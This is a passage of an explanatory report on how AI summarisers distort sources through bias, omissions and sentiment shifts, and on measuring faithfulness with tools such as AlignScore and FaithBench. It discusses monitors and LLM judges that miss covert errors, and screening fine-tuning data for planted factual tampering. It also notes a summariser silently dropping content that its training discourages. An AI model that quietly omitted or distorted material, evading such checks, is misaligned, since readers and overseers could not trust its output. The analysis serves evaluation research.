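For collections of posts, the corresponding rule is proportional representation, which gives each group the same share of the summary as of the source. Women wrote 62% of the Claritin posts, so they would get 62% of the summary. According to *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024), earlier work on summarising several documents at once generally measured fairness this way, although the measure has limitations. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines a fair summary as one that does not under-represent any group, and reports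 that both human-written reference summaries and those by popular language models often fail to meet this standard. A model trained on such references may learn their imbalance.

A summary should faithfully reflect the bias in its source. A historian who asks for a summary of a 1950s newspaper article needs to see how the article treated women, and a model that made that treatment look more equal would hide the evidence. This standard also separates the model's faults from the newspaper's, so a developer knows which ones to correct in the model.

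Even a faithful summary passes on its source's bias. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of problem historical bias, in which a system reflects the world accurately but still does harm, for example by reinforcing a link between women and nursing that it learned from old texts. Thousands of faithful summaries of slanted articles will spread the slant to people who would never have read the articles. In her keynote, Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality such systems follow, and whether today's world can count as neutral after years of discrimination.

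It is also unclear what amplification means for anything other than counts. Suppose a 1,000-word profile of Dr Khan describes her red coat in five words, and a 25-word summary keeps all five. The coat's share of the text rises from 0.5% to 20%. The profile supports every word, so a faithfulness check would find no error, but the summary focuses far more on her appearance than the profile did. A rule against amplification therefore has to cover emphasis as well as truth. Emphasis also matters in the council story, which clearly ranks Khan above Reed. The Khan summary mentions the same people but weakens that ranking.

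A summary of a biased source can often be accurate without repeating the bias, because summaries leave most things out anyway. A model can omit a description of someone's coat without misreporting a profile of them, and it can attribute a loaded description to the journalist instead of repeating it as fact. Accuracy and avoiding bias conflict only when the bias is itself important content. A summary of a politician's speech that leaves out an insult to migrants may spare migrants from reading it, but it misleads voters about the politician.

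### The same summary when only the group changes

Counterfactual fairness requires a summariser to treat two sources alike if they differ only in a person's group. To test this with the council story, a tester would replace Dr Amira Khan with Dr Tariq Khan and "her deputy" with "his deputy", and change nothing else. If the model writes that both Khans "worked on the review with Tom Reed", the pair gives no evidence of gender bias. If it writes that Tariq "led the review" but Amira "worked on" it, gender is the likely reason. However, language models often give different answers to the same request, so one pair proves little. The pattern has to persist over many stories and repeated runs.

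Under this standard, bias in the source cannot easily explain the result, because both versions contain the same facts. The standard also applies to any feature of a summary, including roles, adjectives and order. Some tests use it more narrowly. *HALF* (2025) reuses Steen and Markert's paired news articles, and its criteria are that an unbiased model should name the main character and not add unrelated gendered content. The Khan summary would meet both criteria, so a test limited to them would miss the lost role.

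The replacement name needs care because names can suggest age, class and religion as well as gender. "Amir" is the obvious male form of "Amira", but Amir Khan is also a famous boxer, and the model might draw on information about him from its training data. Steen and Markert kept surnames unchanged to limit such side effects, but their models' summaries still sometimes referred to the real person from the original article despite the new first name. Li and colleagues measured this silent correction.

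It is not always possible to change only the group, because someone's group can be part of what the source is about. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied models' summaries of 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. One Black interviewee talked about growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people. Swapping "Black" and "white" in that interview would produce a story about a different and much less common childhood, so a good summary of it should read differently.

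Subbiah and colleagues left the interviews unchanged and compared the themes that models listed with and without the speaker's race and gender in the prompt, so any shift came from the label. This avoids implausible sources, but it can miss bias, because a model can often infer a speaker's race or gender from the interview and may then apply the same stereotype with or without the label.

Counterfactual fairness also compares a model's summaries only with each other. A model passes if it understates every leader's role equally, or if it repeats the same insult in both summaries. If the council story called Khan "bossy", both versions of the story would contain the word and both summaries might keep it, even though the journalist might never have called a man that.

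Even so, this standard best matches the definition of representational bias, because it separates the effect of a person's group from the effect of the source. It has to be paired with faithfulness, since a model can treat two people equally and misreport both. Equal and proportional shares are more useful for collections of opinions, where the groups consist of the writers rather than the people they describe.

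### When a biased portrayal is also a factual distortion

Factual distortion and representational bias overlap when a model misstates the facts more often, or more harmfully, for one group than for another. The table gives invented phrases from summaries of the two versions of the council story. The third column is based on the assumption that the same pattern recurs across many stories.

| Leader is Dr Amira Khan | Leader is Dr Tariq Khan | Representational bias | Factual distortion |
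|---|---|---|---|
| "said Dr Khan" | "said Dr Khan, who led the review" | yes | no |
| "said Dr Khan, Tom Reed's deputy" | "said Dr Khan, who led the review" | yes | yes, for Amira |
| "Dr Khan said his review had spared night care" | "Dr Khan said his review had spared night care" | yes | yes, for Amira |
| "The workers will leave in May" | "The workers will leave in May" | no | yes, for both |

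In the first row, the model chooses which true detail to keep. Neither phrase is misleading, so the bias lies entirely in that choice. In the second row, the model changes a role stated in the source, so the summary of Amira's review is inaccurate as well as biased.

A counterfactual fairness test that looks for identical wording would miss the error in the third row. The summaries match word for word, but the model has described a woman as a man. If it does this to women doctors and never describes men as women, it misrepresents only one group. Equal treatment therefore has to mean describing each person equally accurately.

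The original Khan summary, with "worked on the review with Tom Reed", falls between the first two rows. The source supports every statement in it, so it is not a factual distortion under the narrow definition. It probably is under the wide one, because many readers would conclude that Khan and Reed were equals, then change their minds if they saw the words "led" and "her deputy". The phrase "said Dr Khan" does not create a similar false impression.

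Guesses based on a name are usually both unfaithful and biased. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a BART summariser that added a footballer's nationality based on his name, calling him Indian when he was named Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when he was named Minh Nguyen. Many people called Nguyen are American, French or Australian, so the name does not establish the nationality and the addition is unfaithful. It is also biased, because the name alone determines which nationality the model adds.

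A shocking distortion is not necessarily evidence of bias. One model summarised an interview about growing up in Black communities as showing a "hatred for white people", which misrepresents what the person said. Another interviewee described doing well at school early on and then sliding into addiction, which he connected with his family. A summary left out the school years and said his whole life had revolved around addiction. Both summaries are unfaithful and harm the person they describe. To show that they are also biased, a researcher would have to find that models summarise comparable remarks by white speakers, or comparable lives in another group, less harshly.

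Steen and Markert suggest that making models more faithful should also reduce bias, because much of the gender bias they found was in invented content. Greater faithfulness should help with guessed nationalities and swapped roles, but it would not help with a model that writes only "said Dr Khan" when Khan is a woman and adds "who led the review" when Khan is a man, because both summaries are already faithful.

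## Why these failures are harder to notice than refusals or obvious errors

A reader can recognize an overt failure from the response alone, but needs the source to notice a covert one. Someone who asks for a summary of the council story and gets "I can't help with that" knows at once that the request has failed. If the summary instead says incorrectly that the workers will leave in May, the reader has no reason to doubt it without the story to hand.

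| Failure | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, garbled text or abuse | "I can't help with that." | The output alone |
| Factual distortion | "The workers will leave in May." | The output and its source |
| Representational bias | Summaries drop the word "led" more often for women than for men | Many outputs with their sources, or a counterfactual pair |

Engineers who work on dependable computer systems use an older pair of terms, signalled and unsignalled failures. A failure is signalled if the system detects it and warns the user, as in a refusal but not in a summary that gives the wrong month. These terms describe what the system detects, while "overt" and "covert" describe what a reader can see. If a model returns garbled text without a warning, the failure is unsignalled but overt. A failure can also stay covert despite a warning. A standing notice that a chatbot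 can make mistakes does not help readers find the wrong month, because the same notice appears under accurate summaries.

### Cases in between

Suppose a source describes a botched evacuation during a flood that killed twelve people. The summaries "Residents celebrated a flood that killed twelve" and "The town coped well with Tuesday's flood" both turn this bad news into good. The first is an overt failure because any reader will suspect an error. The second is plausible, so a reader who hasn't seen the source has no reason to doubt it. People are therefore likely to catch the wildest distortions and miss the moderate ones, which makes the errors they report a poor guide to the errors that occur.

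A model may also refuse part of a request without mentioning it. When summarising a court report on an assault, it might leave out the injuries because its training discourages descriptions of violence. The reader gets a short, coherent summary and can discover the gap only by reading the court report. This failure is covert, although it has the same cause as an ordinary refusal. Adding a sentence such as "I have left out the injuries" would make it overt.

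Whether readers notice an error also depends on what they know. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that specialists commenting on summaries of medical literature noticed that a model sometimes wrongly called its own output a systematic review, which is a formal search of all the evidence on a question. A patient might have missed this error.

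Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a similar case in their audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft doctors' consultation notes. In some notes of telephone consultations, the scribe recorded what the patient said as a physical examination. The doctor who made the call could see the error from the note alone, but a colleague reading it a year later might not know the consultation was by phone.

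A failure is therefore overt or covert for a particular reader. The sensible default is someone with general knowledge who has not read the source, since most summaries are for such people. The claim that covert failures escape these readers rests on four premises:

- Fluent prose gives no warning of an error.
- People read summaries so that they do not have to read the source.
- No single reader sees the comparison that would reveal bias.
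- Automatic monitors mostly look for toxicity, refusals and low overlap scores.

### Fluent prose gives no warning

Careless human writers often leave visible mistakes in their prose. The headache specialists found grammatical errors, choppy passages and a missing word in summaries written by people. The missing word was "oxygen", in a treatment described as "inhalation of 100%". They named "lack of mistakes" as a feature of the summaries they suspected a model had written. A reader who stumbles over a missing word may start to check the facts around it, but gets no such prompt from polished prose.

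Readers seem to rely on these surface clues. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed students' comments on how they recognise false chatbot answers. Just under half mentioned answers that looked inconsistent, illogical or unexpected, and nearly a fifth mentioned problems such as too much detail, vagueness or irrelevance. The sentence "The workers will leave in May" has none of these features.

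In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts correctly attributed only 3 of 33 machine-written abstracts to a model alone, and mistook 3 of 32 human-written ones for a model's. One participant thought a machine-written abstract was by "a well educated researcher". They judged authorship, not accuracy, but their guesses suggest that readers can mistake smooth writing for expertise.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports on the brain activity of 27 people as they read machine-written text, some of it false. Their brain activity reliably predicted which passages were false only when the reader had recognised the error. This gives little support to the idea that readers sense something is off even when they can't say what, and could learn to heed that feeling.

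There is weaker evidence that fluent prose makes readers less alert to errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes readers more likely to accept a wrong answer, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. A direct test would put the same error into polished and clumsy versions of a summary and compare how many readers caught it. The argument here depends only on the weaker claim that readers can't tell from good prose that a summary contains an error.

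### Readers rarely open the source

A summary saves time only if the reader skips the full source. The best figures on how often people go on to the source come from web searches. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, when 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the data covered nearly 69,000 searches. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of cases when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

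These figures do not show that 99% of readers would trust any summary. Many searches are for a minor fact that nobody would bother to check, and the questions that trigger a summary may be easier than the rest. People also opened few results when no summary appeared. Someone summarising a contract before signing it has more reason to look at the original.

Clinicians are a harder test of the argument because checking is part of their job. Fox and colleagues compared notes by the three scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, and verified at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The most common errors included mistakes about allergies and medication, and invented details of the patient's identity. A clinician's signature on every note, which Fox and colleagues point out is the usual reassurance, protects patients only if the clinician catches the errors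 before signing.

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of checking in 2025 with replies to patients' messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors received 18 messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. They could edit each draft before sending it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.

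The study was small, and doctors may take more care when a real patient is waiting. The drafts were also replies, not summaries. Clinicians can be much less willing to use such drafts in ordinary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no answer, so the low figure does not show that the professionals found errors in the drafts they didn't use.

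Having the source in view does not guarantee a proper check either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the images in front of them, while also seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Neither study involved machine-written prose, so deference to automated advice does not depend on fluent language.

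A thorough check also takes time. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a clinician compared pairs of AI summaries with patients' full records. The researchers limited the review to 24 pairs to fit the clinician's available time. A hospital that required the same care for every summary would lose most of the time it hoped to save. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages, which suggested that editing AI drafts may already take as much work as the drafts save.

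### No single reader sees the pattern

Even a reader who opens every source can miss representational bias. Dr Khan led only one review, and there is only one version of the council story about it. If a summary drops the word "led", a careful reader can restore it from the source, but cannot see what the model would have written if Dr Khan's first name had been Tariq.

Even a reader who checks many summaries against their sources can miss a bias. Suppose a model drops the leader's role from 30% of summaries about women and 20% of summaries about men, and a reader checks ten of each. In about 40% of such samples, the role will be missing at least as often for men as for women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the reader would need about 290 summaries of each kind. The stories would also have to be comparable, because a difference in how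 journalists write about men and women could produce the same pattern.

Some people and organisations are better placed than the ordinary reader to notice these failures. Dr Khan would probably notice that a summary had understated her role, although she could not tell whether a man would have lost his too. The editor of a news site that publishes thousands of summaries and the company that runs the model both have enough summaries to compare. Researchers can create the missing version of a story themselves. But each of them has to decide to look for bias and choose a form to look for, such as lost roles or loaded adjectives, and no individual summary is likely to prompt that search.

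A few kinds of bias are easier to spot. Someone who reads many summaries by the XSum-trained model that Steen and Markert tested might notice that they repeatedly describe women, but not men, as the "first" to hold a post. A missing role or a slightly weaker verb does not stand out as much.

### What automatic monitors look for

Developers cannot read every summary, so they rely on software to find the bad ones. A toxicity filter scores text for abusive language, and a refusal counter looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". "Forty council care workers will lose their posts in May" passes both checks. ROUGE does no better, since changing the month still left a score of 0.96. ROUGE also needs a reference summary, which developers have for test sets but rarely for documents that users upload.

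Companies seldom publish the details of their monitoring, so it is hard to tell how many rely on these checks alone. Some systems now use a second language model to compare each output with its source. This can reveal a wrong month but may still miss an omission, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates. One prompt in that paper instructs the judging model to look at "each thing in the note" that differs in wording from the consultation transcript. A model that follows this procedure starts from what the note contains, so it will examine an invented symptom but may never notice an allergy that the note leaves out.

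Ratings of general quality are a poor substitute for checking facts. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used the language model Mistral as the main judge of 103 summaries. Helpfulness correlated at 0.61 with completeness but only 0.34 with faithfulness. Longer summaries tended to seem more useful without being more accurate, and some largely accurate ones had wrong dates or put events in the wrong order. A developer who tracked only helpfulness could see scores improve while these errors remained.

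More thorough checks are possible, but they take a lot of work. Fox and colleagues collected 13,678 possible errors in twelve rounds of searching, then filtered out the unimportant ones. Two AI models tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and only 618 survived. The search was deliberately broad and the test strict, so the numbers do not describe an ordinary monitor, but they suggest that a monitor sensitive enough to catch most covert errors could also produce many false alarms. Staff who see too many false alarms may stop reading them.

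### A change of sentiment that readers could not see

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often summaries change the tone of their source and tested the effect on people's decisions. They gave models 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews to summarise. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their score is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

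$$\varphi = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of summaries and $k$ is the number with a changed label.

| Model | Product reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The twelve figures average 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, covered only the first four models and reported 21.86%. All six models are small or old by current standards, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

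Labelling errors may account for some of the shifts. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, the two labels would differ in up to about 15% of cases even if every summary preserved the tone. That is roughly the rate for the two Llama models on product reviews, but the higher rates are harder to attribute to labelling errors alone. Labelling errors probably cause fewer differences than this estimate, because some star ratings do not match the text and GPT-4o-mini may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way.

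The shifts varied in direction. For the first four models, the most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to tone down praise. In the interviews, the main changes were from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral, which partly cancel out over many summaries. But opposite errors in other summaries don't help someone who reads only one.

For their experiment on buying decisions, Alessa and colleagues chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model summaries of products such as headsets and radios. They chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.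 The gap in purchases is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely, not 32% more likely as the paper's abstract states.

The experiment shows that a covert change can affect what people choose, at least in a hypothetical purchase. It does not show that AI summaries generally make people buy more. Among the first four models, only about 4% of product-review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, the kind of change the participants saw. The experiment also compared the summaries with the original reviews, not with accurate summaries, so some of the effect may come from the summaries being shorter or neater.

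Alessa and colleagues reported a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference in purchases. If both groups made similar numbers of choices, that implies about 700 decisions, or ten per person. The test treats decisions by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty, although such a wide gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that a change of tone can be reasonable editorial judgement. The paper's example partly supports this objection. A customer praises a tablet's apps and low price, complains about its storage and speakers, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. Many shoppers would find the negative summary fair, since the customer was returning the tablet. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should preserve the writer's judgement,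 but this customer's judgement was arguably negative.

The same reviewer pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. People also introduce covert errors. For example, Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that the models "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products", but that figure came from a separate test in which the models judged whether news items were true. Readers could not have known this without looking up the study.

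Telling a model to cover the whole text and not alter its sentiment made little difference. For the larger Llama, the rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews.

### How Apple's false headlines came to light

In December 2024, Apple launched a feature in the UK that groups and summarises the notifications on a user's phone. Within days, a summary under the BBC's name falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, who was in custody over the killing of the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. According to the BBC's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the rest of the notification was accurate, including an item on the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Readers could not tell from the wording that the item about Mangione was less reliable than the one about Syria.

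The BBC knew what it had published and complained to Apple, which declined to comment. TechSpot reports that a journalists' trade body then urged Apple to remove the feature. The database groups Gizmodo's *Apple's AI Disastrously Rewrote a BBC Headline* (2024) with reports of another false summary, which stated that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested.

Someone who glanced at a phone and had not followed the news would have struggled to notice these errors, but the publisher of the original stories could notice them easily. The errors also concerned famous people, so millions of readers could have recognised them as false from other coverage, and the BBC had a strong reason to complain because its reputation was at stake. If the same feature had changed the date of a hospital appointment in a summary of someone's messages, the sender would never have seen the summary,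 and the recipient might have blamed their own memory. Public incidents are therefore evidence that such errors happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

### When an overt failure costs more

An obvious failure can still do more harm than a hidden one. If a model refuses to summarize an unconscious patient's long record for an emergency doctor, the doctor knows that the request has failed but may not have time to read the record. A summary that gives the wrong year for a childhood tonsil operation is harder to notice but almost certainly harmless. The visibility of a failure affects only the chance that someone catches it in time. The harm also depends on how often the failure happens and what follows when it is caught or missed.

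A developer can train a summariser to refuse when it is uncertain, which turns some covert failures into overt ones. A lawyer with a week to read the original documents would probably welcome this, but an emergency doctor might prefer an imperfect summary, as long as it marks the uncertain parts. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether a system should stop rather than continue with a wrong result, since stopping is sensible for a cash machine but dangerous for an aircraft in flight.

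Covert failures tend to last longer than overt ones. If a software update makes a model refuse one request in ten, users complain on the first day and the developer can reverse the update. If the update makes the model omit one allergy in ten from clinical notes, the first complaint may come only after a patient has had a reaction, and the hospital may blame the doctor who signed the note.

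## Measuring factual distortion

ROUGE barely registers a wrong month, so newer measures of factual distortion mostly check the summary directly against its source, without a reference summary. The council summary with "May" in place of "March" makes a useful test case:

> Forty council care workers will lose their posts in May, but night care will not be affected, said Dr Amira Khan, who led the review.

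### Ways to check a summary against its source

An entailment model takes a passage and a sentence and estimates the probability that the passage entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A good model would give a low entailment score to this summary, because of the month, and to the invented strike threat. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six measures in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. One of them, SummaC, applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the summary and one from the source. An accurate sentence that combines facts from two source sentences may therefore get a low score against each of them.

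In question-answering checks, software writes questions from the summary, such as "When will the workers lose their posts?", and answers each one twice, from the summary and from the source. Here the answers are "May" and "March", so the check finds the error. It also finds the strike threat, because the source has no answer to a question about it. But the check misses the date error if no question covers the month. The software can look for omissions by writing questions from the source instead, although many of these will be about details that a summary can leave out, such as who collected the figures.

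Another method splits the summary into short claims and checks each one. The council summary contains about six: 40 workers will lose their posts, they are council care workers, they will go in May, night care will not be affected, Khan said so, and she led the review. Five of the six are right, so the summary scores 0.83, and checking each claim shows which one is wrong. FActScore, an early measure of this kind, checks claims in biographies against outside evidence, so it measures factuality rather than faithfulness.

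A language-model judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction to look for errors. It can apply a wider definition of error than an entailment score, for instance by looking for dropped limits such as "through 26 weeks". But it can easily miss omissions, as with the clinical notes. Human annotators can search the source for missing facts, but they need time to read all of it.

| Measure | Altered fact | Unsupported addition | Misleading omission |
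|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | Usually lowers the score | Usually lowers the score | Missed |
| Question answering | Found if a question covers it | Found if a question covers it | Found only with questions from the source |
| Claim checking | Found and located | Found and located | Missed unless someone also lists the source's main claims |
| Language-model judge | Often found | Often found | Easily missed, even if the prompt mentions omissions |
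| Human annotation | Found by a careful reader | Found by a careful reader | Found by someone who reads the whole source |

### How AlignScore combines sentence scores

AlignScore, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used entailment-based measures. According to Katwe and colleagues, its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets. It scores a summary from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better agreement with the source. The underlying model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software splits a long source into chunks. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) gives the usual chunk size as 350, roughly a page of text.

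The scores for separate passages and sentences then have to become one number. When Mujahid and colleagues applied AlignScore to long documents, they retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with the text around them. They scored the summary sentence against each of these passages, kept the highest score and averaged the results over the whole summary:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{k} M(s_j, d_k)$$

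Here $s_j$ is a sentence of the summary, $m$ is the number of such sentences, $d_k$ is a passage from the source and $M$ is AlignScore's rating of the pair. Taking the highest score makes sense because a source needs to state a fact only once to support it. But if page 3 of a report says the workers will leave in March and page 90 says their departure has been postponed to May, a summary that says March will still get a high score from page 3.

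A larger problem is that averaging sentence scores can hide an error. If a five-sentence summary has one wrong month, its sentences might score 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.05. The mean is still fairly high at 0.79, while the minimum is 0.05. In a twenty-sentence summary with the same single error, the mean would be 0.93. A model could also raise its average by copying a few irrelevant sentences from the source. Developers can test for such inflation by adding text with no factual content, as *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) did with the phrase "The summary entails information in the document."

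Using the minimum avoids this but makes the score depend on the checker's worst mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of faithful sentences, it will reject about 23% of flawless five-sentence summaries and 64% of flawless twenty-sentence ones. *PrefixNLI* (2025) instead reports the share of sentences that the source supports, which would be 0.8 for the five-sentence example. That is easier to interpret than 0.79 but still an average. A list of the failed sentences is more useful than any single number to someone correcting the summary.

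Rewording a summary can also change its score when the facts stay the same. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways meant to preserve their accuracy, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative. AlignScore's scores for the legal summaries fell sharply after paraphrasing, compression or the use of negatives. The scores from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, changed little overall, but it also had trouble with negatives. Some of GPT-4o's edits may have altered the meaning slightly, which would justify a lower score. Mujahid and colleagues tested for this with an entailment model, which is the same kind of tool whose reliability they were examining.

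### Setting a threshold

A developer chooses a threshold score and flags every summary that scores below it. Raising the threshold catches more distortions but also flags more summaries that are accurate. The next table uses invented figures for 10,000 summaries, of which 1,000 contain a distortion.

| Threshold | Distorted summaries flagged | Accurate summaries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
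|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 500 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 950 of 1,000 | 2,700 of 9,000 | 26% |

The five-sentence summary with a mean of 0.79 would pass the lowest of these thresholds and fail the other two. The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged summaries. A hospital might accept many false alarms to catch a wrong allergy, while a news site with two editors could not check 3,650 summaries. Flags are also less reliable when distortions are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 summaries were distorted, a threshold of 0.8 would flag 80 of them along with 990 accurate ones, so about 7% of the flags would be right.

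Developers often set the threshold using summaries they believe to be accurate. They can then choose the rate of false alarms, for example by flagging the lowest-scoring 2%, but they can't estimate how many distortions they will miss, because accurate summaries contain none. Some of the summaries may also be inaccurate. Most of the XSum reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined contained unsupported words, so a threshold based on them would probably be too low.

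Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used this kind of check to screen fine-tuning data for tampering. They had GPT-5-mini change one fact in a summary while keeping its wording and length similar, then flagged summaries whose AlignScore fell below a threshold set on clean data. When a tenth of the training pairs were altered, 88% to 92% of the flagged summaries had been altered, and they reported finding 86% to 90% of all altered summaries. These ranges cover nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

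These results are for the whole screening process, which also included other checks. It began by selecting the 20% of training pairs that most affected the model, which kept only 74% to 81% of the factually altered summaries. The later checks cannot recover the rest, so the reported 86% to 90% must apply only to the altered summaries that were kept. That would put the overall share at about 64% to 73%.

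### How good detectors are now

FaithBench, released in late 2024 and published in 2025, is a demanding test for detectors. It contains human labels for summaries that ten language models wrote of 75 articles. Its creators chose articles on which existing detectors often disagreed, so detectors should do better on ordinary text. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Random guessing gives 50%.

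*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 60.8% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models reached 80.7%, barely better than GPT-4o alone.

Ding and colleagues tested detectors on their own sentence labels, leaving out the ambiguous and out-dependent cases.

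| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx, 70 billion parameters | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Nine in ten of DeepSeek-V3's flags were right, but it missed almost four-fifths of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck had a similar balanced accuracy, but it found a few more errors and raised many more false alarms.

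The test may overstate GPT-5's performance. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 and four other models to look for mistakes in the human labels, and the annotators reconsidered a label whenever any of the models disagreed with it. This can correct real mistakes, but it can also move the labels towards GPT-5's judgements. The web pages in the first row were those the annotators had collected while labelling, which are better sources than a detector would normally have.

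Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced FaithLens, an eight-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict on each claim and explains it. To train it, they had a larger DeepSeek model judge claims and write explanations. They trained FaithLens on the examples where the verdict matched the existing label, the explanation made the correct label more likely, and the example improved predictions on a varied set of other cases. They then trained it further with rewards for correct verdicts, for the required format and for explanations that led a plain Llama model to the right verdict. An explanation that leads Llama to the right verdict for the wrong reason gets the same reward as a sound one, so the explanations are not proof of the verdicts.

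Si and colleagues report that FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks, several of which involve summaries. Large models had already improved considerably on some of these tasks. On the CNN/DailyMail task, GPT-4o scored 62.3 out of 100, o3 67.8 and GPT-5.2 87.9. A model as small as FaithLens could check thousands of summaries at much lower cost.

### An index for names, relations and figures

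The Composite Hallucination Index of Katwe and colleagues does without a language-model judge, but it requires a reference summary. Software extracts names, relations and quantities from the source, the summary and the reference, then scores each type of detail separately. For names and quantities, the formula is:

$$H = \frac{e^{EF}+e^{PH}}{e^{EF}+e^{PH}+e^{OF}+e^{NH}+e^{LF}}$$

Each exponent is a fraction between 0 and 1. $EF$ measures the overlap among the source, reference and summary, $PH$ the overlap between the summary and the reference, and $OF$ the overlap between the summary and the source. $NH$ is the share of the summary's details that appear in neither the source nor the reference, and $LF$ is meant to capture details lost from the reference. The score for relations has a sixth term. The index is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a low score reduces it more than it would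 reduce an ordinary average.

Katwe and colleagues describe the scores as running from 0 to 1, but with these fractions the formula can only give values between about 0.20 and 0.64. If all three texts contain exactly the same names, the name score is 0.50. It is also 0.50 if the summary's names all match the reference and none occur in the source, so the index can miss an error that the reference shares. Suppose the price is the only figure in the Goldman Sachs summary and every other detail matches. The wrong price then lowers the index from 0.53 to 0.42, a visible drop, but much smaller than users would expect on a scale from 0 to 1.

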